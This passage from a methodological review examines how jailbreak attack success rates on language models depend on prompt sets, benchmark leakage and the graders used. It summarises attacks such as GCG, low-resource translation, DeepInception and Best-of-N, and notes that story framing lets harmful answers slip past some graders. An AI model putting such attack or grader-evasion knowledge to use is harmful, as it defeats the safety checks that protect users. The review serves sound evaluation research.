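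The grading could not correct for harmless questions in the test. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to check whether a response went beyond rephrasing the question, whether it answered as the attacker would want, and whether it contained anything the question had asked for. None of these checks concerns harm, so a helpful answer to a harmless question passes all three. GPT-4 Turbo's grades matched those of human annotators on 95% of 640 responses, which is good evidence that it could recognise an answer but does not show that the questions were harmful.

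### Ten questions about politics

Chu and colleagues report that political activities had the highest attack success rate of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at least 80%, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibits them. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. That policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They found that answering one question would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly not violate it.

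The question that is a clear violation asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it in the example answers. Many of the others begin with "Can you" and leave out details that a real request would include, so a model may reasonably take them as questions about its abilities. When asked for many social media posts promoting "my political campaign", Llama 3 wrote none and asked for more information. Another question asks for campaign emails for different demographic groups but doesn't mention politics, and two of Llama 3's three sample emails were company marketing.

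If two of the ten questions are harmless, an attack can produce policy violations on at most 80% of the questions when every borderline answer counts as a violation, and on at most 10% when only the clear violation counts. The published averages over all the jailbreaks are 85% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for GPT-4, so some of the successes must be answers to harmless questions.

The claim also attributes to the jailbreaks a result that plain requests achieved more often. Across the nine models, the political questions succeeded 86% of the time with no attack and 70% with a jailbreak. The average jailbreak lowered the success rate in all six permissive categories, but raised it from 3% to 42% for illegal activities. Chu and colleagues suggest that some models recognise well-known jailbreak text and refuse any request that contains it, while others cannot interpret encoded requests. The attack success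 rate in the permissive categories therefore partly reflects how often a jailbreak prevents an answer that the model would otherwise have given.

They defend the questions by arguing that the high no-attack rates reflect a shortcoming in the models. Raters in safety training may have paid less attention to categories that seem less harmful, or the companies may have accepted some violations to keep their models useful. This argument may be right for some of the 60 questions, since Chouldechova and her co-authors published a verdict on each question for only one category. But it holds only if the questions break the policy, and most of the political ones do not clearly do so.

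Because the test merges the developers' policies, it penalises Google's PaLM 2 for breaking rules that Google had not stated. By Chu and colleagues' count, only OpenAI and Microsoft explicitly restrict political activities, and only OpenAI and Meta explicitly require disclosure of AI use. Chu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise readers to use the results that fit their own case. Beyer and colleagues would limit a shared test to content that most or all developers consider harmful, so that no model is penalised for something its developer chose to allow.

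### How the mix of prompts moves the rate

In most papers, the questions come from a public collection. Researchers often test only part of it to save computation, concentrate on harder examples or remove poor ones. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, in many cases with little or no explanation of how they were chosen. So two evaluations can both use HarmBench but have few prompts in common.

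The choice of harmful prompts affects the attack success rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests about weapons and 70% of requests about election campaigning. On a set divided equally between the two, its attack success rate is 40%. On a set with 90% weapons requests, it is 16%. Now suppose the developer releases a new model that is worse in both categories, at 15% and 75%, and tests it only on the second set.

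| Model | Weapons requests | Campaign requests | Rate on equal mix | Rate on 90% weapons mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 70% | 40% | 16% |
| New | 15% | 75% | 45% | 21% |

A reader who compares the old model's published 40% with the new model's 21% would conclude that the risk had roughly halved. Publishing the rate for each category would expose the mistake and let anyone recalculate both totals with the same mix of categories. The recalculation assumes that the prompts within each category are about equally hard in the two sets, which may not hold when different people wrote them.

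Real collections differ by at least this much. Chu and colleagues sorted a random 100 of AdvBench's 520 prompts into their own categories. Illegal activities, physical harm and malicious software made up 62 of the 100, and the six permissive categories made up two. Weighting their no-attack rates by this mix lowers the average across the models from about 41% to about 10%. This calculation leaves out two child endangerment prompts, for which they have no rate. Testing the models on AdvBench's own prompts might give a different figure, but the models would look far safer without any change in how they answer any question.

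The mix of prompts can also change which attack ranks first. The table uses the category results for Llama 3.1 8B. LAA adds a string found by random search to a prewritten template, and AutoDAN evolves existing jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.

| Attack on Llama 3.1 8B | All 160 questions | 60 in the permissive categories | The other 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 85% | 11% |
| LAA | 55% | 97% | 30% |
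| AutoDAN | 50% | 79% | 34% |
| GCG | 48% | 76% | 32% |

LAA leads on the full set because it succeeds almost every time on questions that the model mostly answers anyway. On the other 100 questions, it does worse than both rivals. Gaps this small could be due to chance, so the table does not establish that AutoDAN is the better attack, but it gives little reason to think that LAA is better. An author could reasonably drop the 60 questions as harmless, and would then report 30% for an attack that an earlier paper had put at 55%.

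Category rates also don't show which kinds of harm a model handles worst. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across categories, so a model may get easy prompts on adult content and much harder ones on hate. Comparing categories would make sense if the prompts came from real use. A higher rate for one category would then mean that users who ask for that kind of harmful content get it more often.

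Many AdvBench prompts are also repetitive. Chu and colleagues counted 24 prompts about bombs, so a model that stopped answering those alone would improve by almost five percentage points. *Intent Laundering* (2026) used a similarity score and found that more than 45% of the prompts were near-identical to others at a threshold of 0.95. The share of unique prompts reached 85% only at a threshold of 0.99, which requires a closer match for two prompts to count as duplicates. Many researchers have responded by testing on a selected set of 50 prompts, which removes repetition but makes their results hard to compare with those from the full 520.

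Both versions remain in use. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) used an AdvBench subset from an earlier paper and cut HarmBench to 100 prompts spread evenly over its categories. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists the full AdvBench among its test sets, and *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its prompts as 520 "distinct" behaviours. Adding a second collection does not always provide an independent check. Beyer and colleagues note that JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts overlap with AdvBench.

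### Leakage from the test into the defence

Repetition also makes it easier for a defence to overfit to the test. If developers train a model to refuse a benchmark's prompts and then test it on the same prompts or close variants, a problem known as leakage, the low attack success rate may not carry over to other requests. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* runs this risk because its defence trains on scenarios drawn from HarmBench and AdvBench, among other sources, and its tests also use prompts from those two. The result supports a claim about new requests only if the training and test prompts are separate.

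A benchmark can leak through its target phrases as well. The collections supply the opening that GCG aims for on each prompt, and nearly all of these openings follow the same "Sure, here is" pattern. GCG works by lowering the loss on that opening:

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(t_j\mid x,t_1,\ldots,t_{j-1}),$$

where $x$ is the input, $t_1,\ldots,t_m$ are the tokens of the opening, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after those before it. A high loss means that the model is unlikely to begin this way. Training a model against the phrase raises the loss and makes GCG's search harder, even if the model would give the same harmful help after a different opening.

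Beyer and colleagues looked for signs of this with a harmless request for a blog post about training a language model with a popular software library. They measured the loss on a reply beginning "Sure, here's a blog post". Several models with extra safety training had extremely high losses, which they suggest is probably because the training data contained similar openings. The evidence is indirect and comes from one prompt. The experiment did not test whether these models would help with harmful requests after some other opening.

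R2D2 is weak against PAIR, which relies much less on the target phrases than GCG does. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between PAIR and GCG. A cleaner test would run GCG on R2D2 twice with the same prompts and number of steps, once targeting the benchmark's openings and once targeting openings that R2D2 tends to use. If the second run succeeded much more often, the target phrase would account for the difference.

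Attacks can also benefit from leakage. One of the 17 jailbreaks, AdvPrompter, uses a language model that Chu and colleagues trained on AdvBench, which was also one source of their 160 questions. Any overlap would have given AdvPrompter an advantage over attacks with no such training, but its average success rate of 34% was still among the lowest in the study.

### Small sets and a shared development split

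The main argument for small sets is that they save computing time. Chu and colleagues needed an average of 36 hours per model to run GCG on 160 questions. At that speed, the full AdvBench would take almost five days per model, and a paper may need to test several models, defences and settings. A small set lets researchers with little computing power try an idea and drop it quickly if it fails.

Small sets are also enough to show large effects. Beyer and colleagues, who argue for bigger collections, accept that earlier researchers needed only 50 prompts to show convincingly that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high success rates. They also cite a finding that 100 carefully selected questions can reliably approximate a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions. This finding gives only limited support for the subsets used in jailbreak papers,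 since few authors select their prompts that carefully, and a subset that predicts scores on ordinary questions might not predict success under attack.

For the field as a whole, the savings are smaller than they appear, because when each paper picks its own subset, the next group has to rerun every older attack, and sometimes retrain the defences, before it can compare results. Beyer and colleagues propose that each new dataset include a small, fixed development split as well as the full set. Researchers would use the split for quick experiments and the full set for their main claims. Two groups that could run only the split would at least have used the same prompts. Reviewers might come to accept results on the split as sufficient, so Beyer and colleagues also ask dataset authors to state what each part can support and reviewers to insist on the full set for key claims.

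A fixed split makes the choice of prompts consistent, but if the questions are harmless, everyone will get the same misleading rate. Fixed public prompts also leak more easily, so Beyer and colleagues want separate splits for training and testing. They also want new held-out test prompts released regularly, perhaps every quarter. Each release would change the test again, so comparing a model with its successor would often require a bridging run.

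## Eight attacks scored by three graders

Two evaluators who run the same attacks on the same requests and models can publish very different attack success rates if they grade the responses differently. Nguyen and colleagues, at the University of Oldenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, ran eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests against three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) and scored the responses with three graders. An attack that translates the request into another language ranked first under two graders and last under the third.

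### The graders and the attacks

The first grader was keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals. The second was the classifier that came with Generation Exploitation. It was trained on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. It gives each response a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

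The third was Qwen3-30B, a general language model, following the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. It first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ the rating for convincingness. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 again counted as a success. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, which passes, while two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, which fails. Under the instructions, a response with nothing specific to help the user counts as a refusal even if the model never declined.

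The translation attack puts each request into four low-resource languages (those with little text available for training), namely Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. It translates the four responses back into English and counts as successful if any one of them succeeds. DeepInception sets the request inside a science-fiction story with several nested layers. The in-context attack opens with 20 examples of harmful requests and answers. The persuasion attack has a language model reword the request using five persuasive techniques, while the rewriting attack has the target model reword it. The other three attacks are GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR.

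The table gives successes out of 150, from 50 requests on each of three models. It is more useful for comparing the graders on each attack than for ranking the attacks. A ranking would be unfair because the attacks drew between one and 25 responses per request.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Rewriting | 132 | 23 | 34 |
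| DeepInception | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| GCG | 99 | 32 | 40 |
| AutoDAN | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| Persuasion | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| In-context | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| No attack | 19 | 2 | 12 |

### Translations that counted as answers

The translation attack had a success rate of 96.0% when graded by keywords, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the Qwen3 grader. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. For example, it answered a request for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer with a garbled English version of that request.

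A translated request contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a successful attack. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 Vicuna responses as successes, which means at least 21 of those were translations. The harmful words in the repeated request may have triggered the classifier, but the study did not test this.

The classifier was far more lenient than the Qwen3 grader on translations but far stricter on DeepInception's stories, where it found no successes in 150 cases and the Qwen3 grader found 56. Even keyword matching was not always the most lenient. On Vicuna, it counted 46 successes for the persuasion attack where the Qwen3 grader counted all 50, perhaps because a response can include a refusal phrase and still help. Since the differences change direction from one attack to another, no single correction can convert one grader's rates into another's.

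Reading the translations provides good evidence that the Qwen3 grader was right to reject most of them. There is no such evidence for DeepInception. The classifier may have missed harmful content because it was in a story, or the Qwen3 grader may have given credit for vivid fiction that would help nobody. Deciding between these explanations would require independent labels for the individual responses, which the study did not have.

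The ranking of the models was more stable. Over the eight attacks, Vicuna failed most often and Llama 2 least often under all three graders. But Vicuna's failure rate was about twice Llama 2's under the keyword grader (87% against 45%) and almost five times as high under the Qwen3 grader (47% against 10%).

### The follow-up experiments and the study's limits

The ranking of attacks can change even when the grader stays the same. The Qwen3 grader scored both sides of the earlier Vicuna comparison, in which DeepInception (the story attack) went from 32 points behind rewriting to 50 points ahead when the responses allowed and the number of parallel searches both changed. The grader and the arrangement of attempts can each reverse a ranking, so a fair comparison needs to match both.

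The number of attempts and the choice of grader also interact. When Llama 2 received each unaltered request 100 times, the success rate was 50% with the Qwen3 grader, 80% with the classifier and 100% with keyword matching. Keyword matching reached 100% because every request drew at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 failed responses.

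Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and they did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 144 and 4, but it could explain many of the smaller gaps. Besides grading, Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which it then ranked first, and guided PAIR's search. Nobody has checked its accuracy as a grader in this setting.

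The paper reports that all three procedures drew on the same generated responses, but the thesis it is based on does not fully specify which responses each grader received. When an attack produced several responses, keyword matching counted a success if any of them passed, a separate model chose one for the classifier, and the Qwen3 grader took its highest score. The 93-point gap for translation therefore reflects differences between the complete procedures, not only between the graders.

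The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. For translation on Vicuna, the Qwen3 grader's results are three successes and a mean score of 0.035 over 50 requests, which totals 1.75. Under the formula, the lowest passing score is 0.625, so three successes would total at least 1.875. A cut-off of "0.5 or more" would fit the figures. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the thesis leaves the rescaling out of its equation and that the code still needs checking. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main result.

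### From missing refusals to useful help

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG and AdvBench, counted an attack as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the request, and allowed for human judgement in deciding this. Keyword matching was an easier substitute for that judgement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak studies often relied on it.

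Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), who introduced the translation attack in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, had people sort GPT-4's responses into those that engaged with the request, those that refused and those that were unclear. They counted only the first group as successes. They had already noticed that GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request. In Zulu, 53% of responses engaged with the request, while 83% did not refuse. In Hmong, the figures were 29% and 95%. Of the four languages, Zulu had the highest rate of engagement and Hmong had the highest rate of non-refusal.

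A model can engage with a request without helping with it. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the 43% success rate reported for Scots Gaelic, they found the responses generally vacuous or incoherent. They designed StrongREJECT to measure useful information rather than mere engagement. On 1,361 responses that people had rated from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored an average of 0.484 above the human ratings, and StrongREJECT 0.012 above.

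To test why so many jailbreaks produce empty answers, they also applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety restrictions. Dolphin would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any fall in its scores had to come from a loss of ability. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on harmless general knowledge questions. An unusual encoding or language may stop a model from refusing partly because the model no longer understands the request well, so a grader that looks only for refusals can favour the wrong attacks.

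Definitions have continued to change. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate grading guidelines for each question, which reduced the variance between graders by at least 76%. The wording of the instructions matters even when the underlying model is the same, since five published grading methods that Mu ran on one language model still differed in how well they agreed with human labels. *JailbreakBench* (2024) adopted Llama-3-70B as its grader but left open replacing it if a consistently better one appeared. That policy is sensible for accuracy, but rates from before and after a replacement would not be comparable.

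### Graders that miss harmful answers

A newer grader can also err in the opposite direction from keyword matching. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same responses with the same instructions. Combining 100 harmful requests with nine kinds of attack gave 900 responses per target model. Each grader had to label each response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Evasion meant that the target model did not refuse but gave no usable harmful detail.

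The share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% when Llama-3.1-8B graded them to 24.8% when gpt-oss-20b did. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of Gemma 3 12B's responses as compliance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference grader, labelled 128 that way. The two graders still agreed on 78% of Gemma's responses because most were plain refusals that both recognised. A developer who checked only overall agreement could have adopted Llama-3.1-8B and reported an attack success rate of zero.

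Three graders with 8 or 9 billion parameters had this problem, mostly labelling harmful answers as evasion. The likely cause is that the instructions mention fiction, role play and general overviews as forms of evasion, although they also tell the grader to judge substance over form. Among the Qwen2.5 responses to attacks framed as fiction, Gemini labelled 26 answers as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of these 26 as compliance, while gpt-oss-20b labelled all of them as compliance. Size alone does not explain the failure, since gpt-oss-20b labelled slightly more responses as compliance than gpt-oss-120b did. Bin Safi did not treat any grader as correct, but people who labelled a sample of the responses found more compliance than Gemini did, which suggests that the small models were undercounting.

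The label a paper counts as a successful attack can matter as much as the choice of grader. Gemini labeled 52.0% of the Qwen2.5 responses as something other than refusal, and 16.9% as compliance. If a developer reported non-refusals one year and compliance the next, the risk would appear to have fallen by two thirds, even though the model, responses and grader were the same.

Neither rate is better for every purpose. The non-refusal rate varied less between graders, from 38.4% to 61.4%, but it depended heavily on how Bin Safi resolved unclear cases. In one such case, a model was asked how to steal card data and explained how to protect it. Three decisions about such cases, made after the grading, raised Claude Opus 5's non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, but its compliance rate only from 21.8% to 22.0%. Bin Safi recommends publishing both rates along with the number of times the grader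 used each label. A count of 180 evasions and no compliance, for example, is a clear reason to read some of the evasions.

### Scanning tools with built-in graders

Many security teams use the grader that comes with their scanning software. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines Garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model many kinds of attack and reports a success rate for each. Most of Garak's graders (82%) apply fixed rules, such as searching for certain strings. Erez and colleagues scanned three models and regraded the same responses with Grok 4.1. Grok and Garak's graders disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of the responses in six.

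They then used GPT-5.2 as an independent check. Garak's graders matched its verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89%. In the "misleading" category, Garak's grader matched only 2%. But fixed rules matched more often than Grok in four of the 22 categories, including TAP (82% against 75%). Replacing every grader was therefore slightly less accurate than replacing 17 of them. These accuracies measure agreement with another language model, although GPT-5.2's verdicts matched a human annotator's on 93% of a sample of 200.

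Erez and colleagues estimate that a reported rate can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the grader. This is a worst case because the figure is the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and two success rates can differ by that much only if every disagreement goes the same way. In practice, if a software update changes a grader between two scans, a team that scans its system regularly could mistake the result for a change in the system.

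### Rescoring saved responses

Before comparing attack success rates from two dates, an evaluator should grade the saved responses from both dates with the same grader. In the Oldenburg results, the eight attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Llama 2 when graded by keywords, and 47% of the time against Vicuna when graded by Qwen3. If one report gave the first figure and a later report gave the second, the two models would look about equally safe, although Vicuna failed roughly two to five times as often as Llama 2 under every grader that scored both.

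Rescoring is usually cheap because nobody has to run the attacks or the target models again. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can run grading separately. The institute's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to score a saved log without generating the responses again, and its *inspect score* lists options for changing the grading model or scoring method. In the Garak study, grading a full scan with Grok cost $5.25.

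Two sets of scores may not be comparable even if their graders have the same name. Souly and colleagues ran StrongREJECT with GPT-4o-mini and scored responses from 0 to 1. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, a version for Inspect, uses GPT-4o by default and reports scores from 0 to 5 without rescaling them. A response with two ratings of 3 gets 0.5 on the original scale and 3 in the Inspect version. Dividing that 3 by 5 gives 0.6, so the response would pass the Oldenburg cut-off, which it failed on the original scale. Companies can also change a hosted model, so regrading both sets of responses together is safer than grading only the new set and reusing the old scores.

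An evaluator can rescore only saved responses. If an attack stopped as soon as its original grader reported a success, there are no later attempts to rescore. A search that stopped at a translated request might have found a harmful answer on its next attempt, but a stricter grader applied later would record a failure. The evaluator then has to rerun the attack on the old model, using the new grader to decide when to stop. A rerun is also necessary if the developer kept only the scores. If the old model is no longer available for a rerun, the two published rates cannot be reliably compared.

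## A human check of responses that graders called harmful

Scoring two sets of responses with the same grader removes one confound, but the grader may still make more mistakes on one set than on the other. Two equally safe models can then get different attack success rates. The comparison looks fair because the test didn't change, and people will find the error only if they read some of the responses.

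### How grading errors change a rate

Suppose an attack draws one response per base prompt, and a share $a$ of those responses truly meet the definition of success. A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. True successes add TPR × $a$ to the measured rate and failures add FPR × $(1-a)$, so on average

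$$\text{measured rate}=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two models that each give a harmful response half the time. The grader is right about 80% of the responses from each model, but it labels 46% of one model's responses harmful and 60% of the other's. For each model, only one pair of false positive and false negative rates fits these figures.

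| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| Model B | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

The grader misses more of model A's harmful responses and wrongly counts more of model B's harmless ones. Both mistakes reduce accuracy equally, but missing a harmful response lowers the measured attack success rate, while counting a harmless one raises it. A comparison of two models can therefore be biased even when the grader is equally accurate on both.

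If the grader's error rates were the same on both models, the measured difference would be the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. For example, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 would turn a true gap of 20 points into a measured gap of 16. As long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, equal error rates shrink the gap but do not reverse it. If the error rates differ between the models, they can create a gap where none exists or reverse a real one.

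False positives matter most for well-defended models, because true successes are rare. If a grader has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, a model with a true attack success rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 6.7%, and a model with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 5.9%. If the grader's FPR were 0.06 on the second model's responses, that model's measured rate would be 6.8%, and it would look slightly worse than the first even though it fails half as often.

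### Errors that differ by model and by writing style

Real graders make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based grader and GPT-4 both often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake on other models.

Beyer and colleagues describe a case in which human grading removed most of a published difference between two models. Guan and colleagues had compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. With an automated grader, o1 failed on about 12.5% and Claude on about 21.1%, according to figures Beyer and colleagues read off a chart. Human graders, whose results were in the appendix, put the rates at 8% and 10%. The automated grader had overstated o1's rate by 4.5 points and Claude's by 11.1, so human grading reduced the gap from 8.6 points to 2. Beyer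 and colleagues add that Guan and colleagues' overall findings remain well supported because they also rest on larger internal tests.

To see how common such differences are, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench prompts. They scored 5,269,564 responses with two popular graders, HarmBench's classifier (based on Llama 2 13B) and a small model that the StrongREJECT team had fine-tuned for grading. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower attack success rates, and the gap varied, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. A constant gap would do little harm, but this one differed widely even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B.

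The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which grader was more accurate, or whether the graders were right when they agreed. Beyer and colleagues also counted a base prompt as broken if any response during the attack succeeded, so graders that rarely disagreed about individual responses could still disagree about many prompts.

Style is one likely source of these differences. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels agreed with them on at least 99% of the rewritten responses in each style. Bulleted lists made all four graders slightly more accurate. Stories had larger effects, shown below with the result for the original responses first in each cell.

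| Grader | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses counted as harmful | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, since half the responses were harmful. If a developer released a model that put the same harmful content into stories, HarmBench's grader would show a drop of 16 points. With only 50 harmful responses, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but the HarmBench grader missed 12 more of the 50 after the rewriting. Such a grader might underrate attacks like DeepInception, which sets requests inside a story.

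### False positives over many attempts

An at-least-once rate gives the grader many chances to make a mistake. If its errors are independent, false positives accumulate by the same formula as true successes, $1-(1-p)^K$, with the FPR in place of $p$. In the earlier example, an FPR of 1% gave a 63% chance of a false success over 100 failed responses. Over the 10,000 responses that Best-of-N may draw, an FPR of 0.01% gives the same chance. Keeping that chance below 5% over 10,000 responses would require an FPR of no more than about 1 in 195,000.

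More attempts make false positives more serious and misses less so, which favours attacks that draw many responses. A grader that misses 24% of harmful responses would miss all five harmful responses to the same prompt less than once in a thousand times. The formula probably overstates the false-positive problem somewhat, because a grader's errors tend to cluster on particular prompts. If it wrongly counts half the responses to a few prompts as harmful and none of the rest, extra attempts add false successes only on those few.

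*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports a manual review of every response that the grader counted as a success. It also used filters to keep the attack from stopping at a false positive. For example, a response had to be longer than 50 words and differ from the request by more than eight words. When reviewers rejected a response, the search on that prompt had already ended, so the prompt counted as a failure even if a later attempt might have worked. The paper attributes an apparent ceiling in its results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this. Its published attack success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore contain few grading errors and may be slightly too low.

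### The Coin Flip audit

Other researchers often run Best-of-N without a human check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from a team at the Technical University of Munich and the Mila institute in Montreal, examined how much this matters. The team tested five attack methods on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench prompts. The methods were repeating the request unaltered, PAIR, GCG, a version of GCG that optimises directly for a grader's score, and Best-of-N. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned grader scored the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A label of 3 or more counted as harmful.

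Some of the paper's figures conflict. One passage gives 6,442 labels, but the researchers labelled 2,370 responses and hired annotators labelled 4,272, which makes 6,642. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are evidently swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper reports fewer responses at each higher score. On this reading, people judged about 78% of the flagged responses harmless.

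The researchers then drew 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack. They tested four other graders on these responses, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3. On average, the graders did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With unaltered requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing a grader's cut-off would not have helped much. For another grader, JailJudge, the chance that a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

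The researchers labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, because most of the rest would have been obvious refusals. This was a reasonable way to save money, but it rules out any estimate of accuracy on all responses. Every harmless response in the set was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, and the set excluded the plain refusals and other harmless responses that it had correctly left unflagged. Graders tend to make similar mistakes, so the set was also likely to be hard for the other four.

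The same graders did much better on responses that no grader had selected. Mu tested HarmBench's classifier on 400 human-labelled responses and found it 88.3% accurate. A general language model applying StrongREJECT's written instructions was 89.5% accurate. On a second set of 330 responses, which excluded refusals, the StrongREJECT method reached 93.0%. In that set, 22% of responses were successful jailbreaks, the same share as in the Munich data, so the low share of harmful responses can't by itself explain the near-chance results.

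A grader can be accurate overall and still greatly inflate the attack success rate. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 responses are refusals that every grader recognises. StrongREJECT flags the other 500, of which 110 are harmful. A second grader that classifies only 55% of those 500 correctly is still correct on nearly 98% of all 10,000. But it counts about 236 successes instead of 110, which more than doubles the measured rate. It is misleading to call these graders a "coin flip" in general, but they can be that unreliable on the responses that determine an attack success rate.

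### Correcting a rate for precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the measured attack success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. Labelling only flagged responses distorts the accuracy results, but it is a sound way to estimate precision. In the paper's lead example, Best-of-N has the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This is good evidence that a ranking based on an automated grader can be wrong. It does not undermine the original Best-of-N results, which humans had already reviewed.

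Precision doesn't account for successes the grader missed. Multiplying the measured rate by precision gives TPR × $a$, which is below the true rate $a$ unless the grader catches every success. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, precision is 83% for model A and 75% for model B, and the corrected rates are 38% and 45%. The correction reduces the false gap from 14 points to 7, but both rates are now below the true 50%.

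Using both error rates fixes this. Rearranging the first formula gives

$$a=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}},$$

which returns 50% for both models. Epidemiologists have long used this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. It requires human labels for some responses that the grader did not flag, because the missed successes are among them.

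The TPR and FPR are estimates, and they add more uncertainty to the corrected rate when they are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals that include this uncertainty. In one of its examples, the grader has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and the measured rate is 30%. An interval narrower than ten percentage points then requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited machine-graded responses.

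Error rates should be estimated separately for each model. Applying model A's error rates to model B would raise B's rate from 60% to 73%, widening the false gap to 23 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data, though for factual answers rather than safety. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A Mistral model used as the grader put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates avoided this confident wrong answer but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, because the grader was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers and the formula therefore divided by a number close to zero. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the estimator with the most favourable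 result.

### How many responses to check, and which ones

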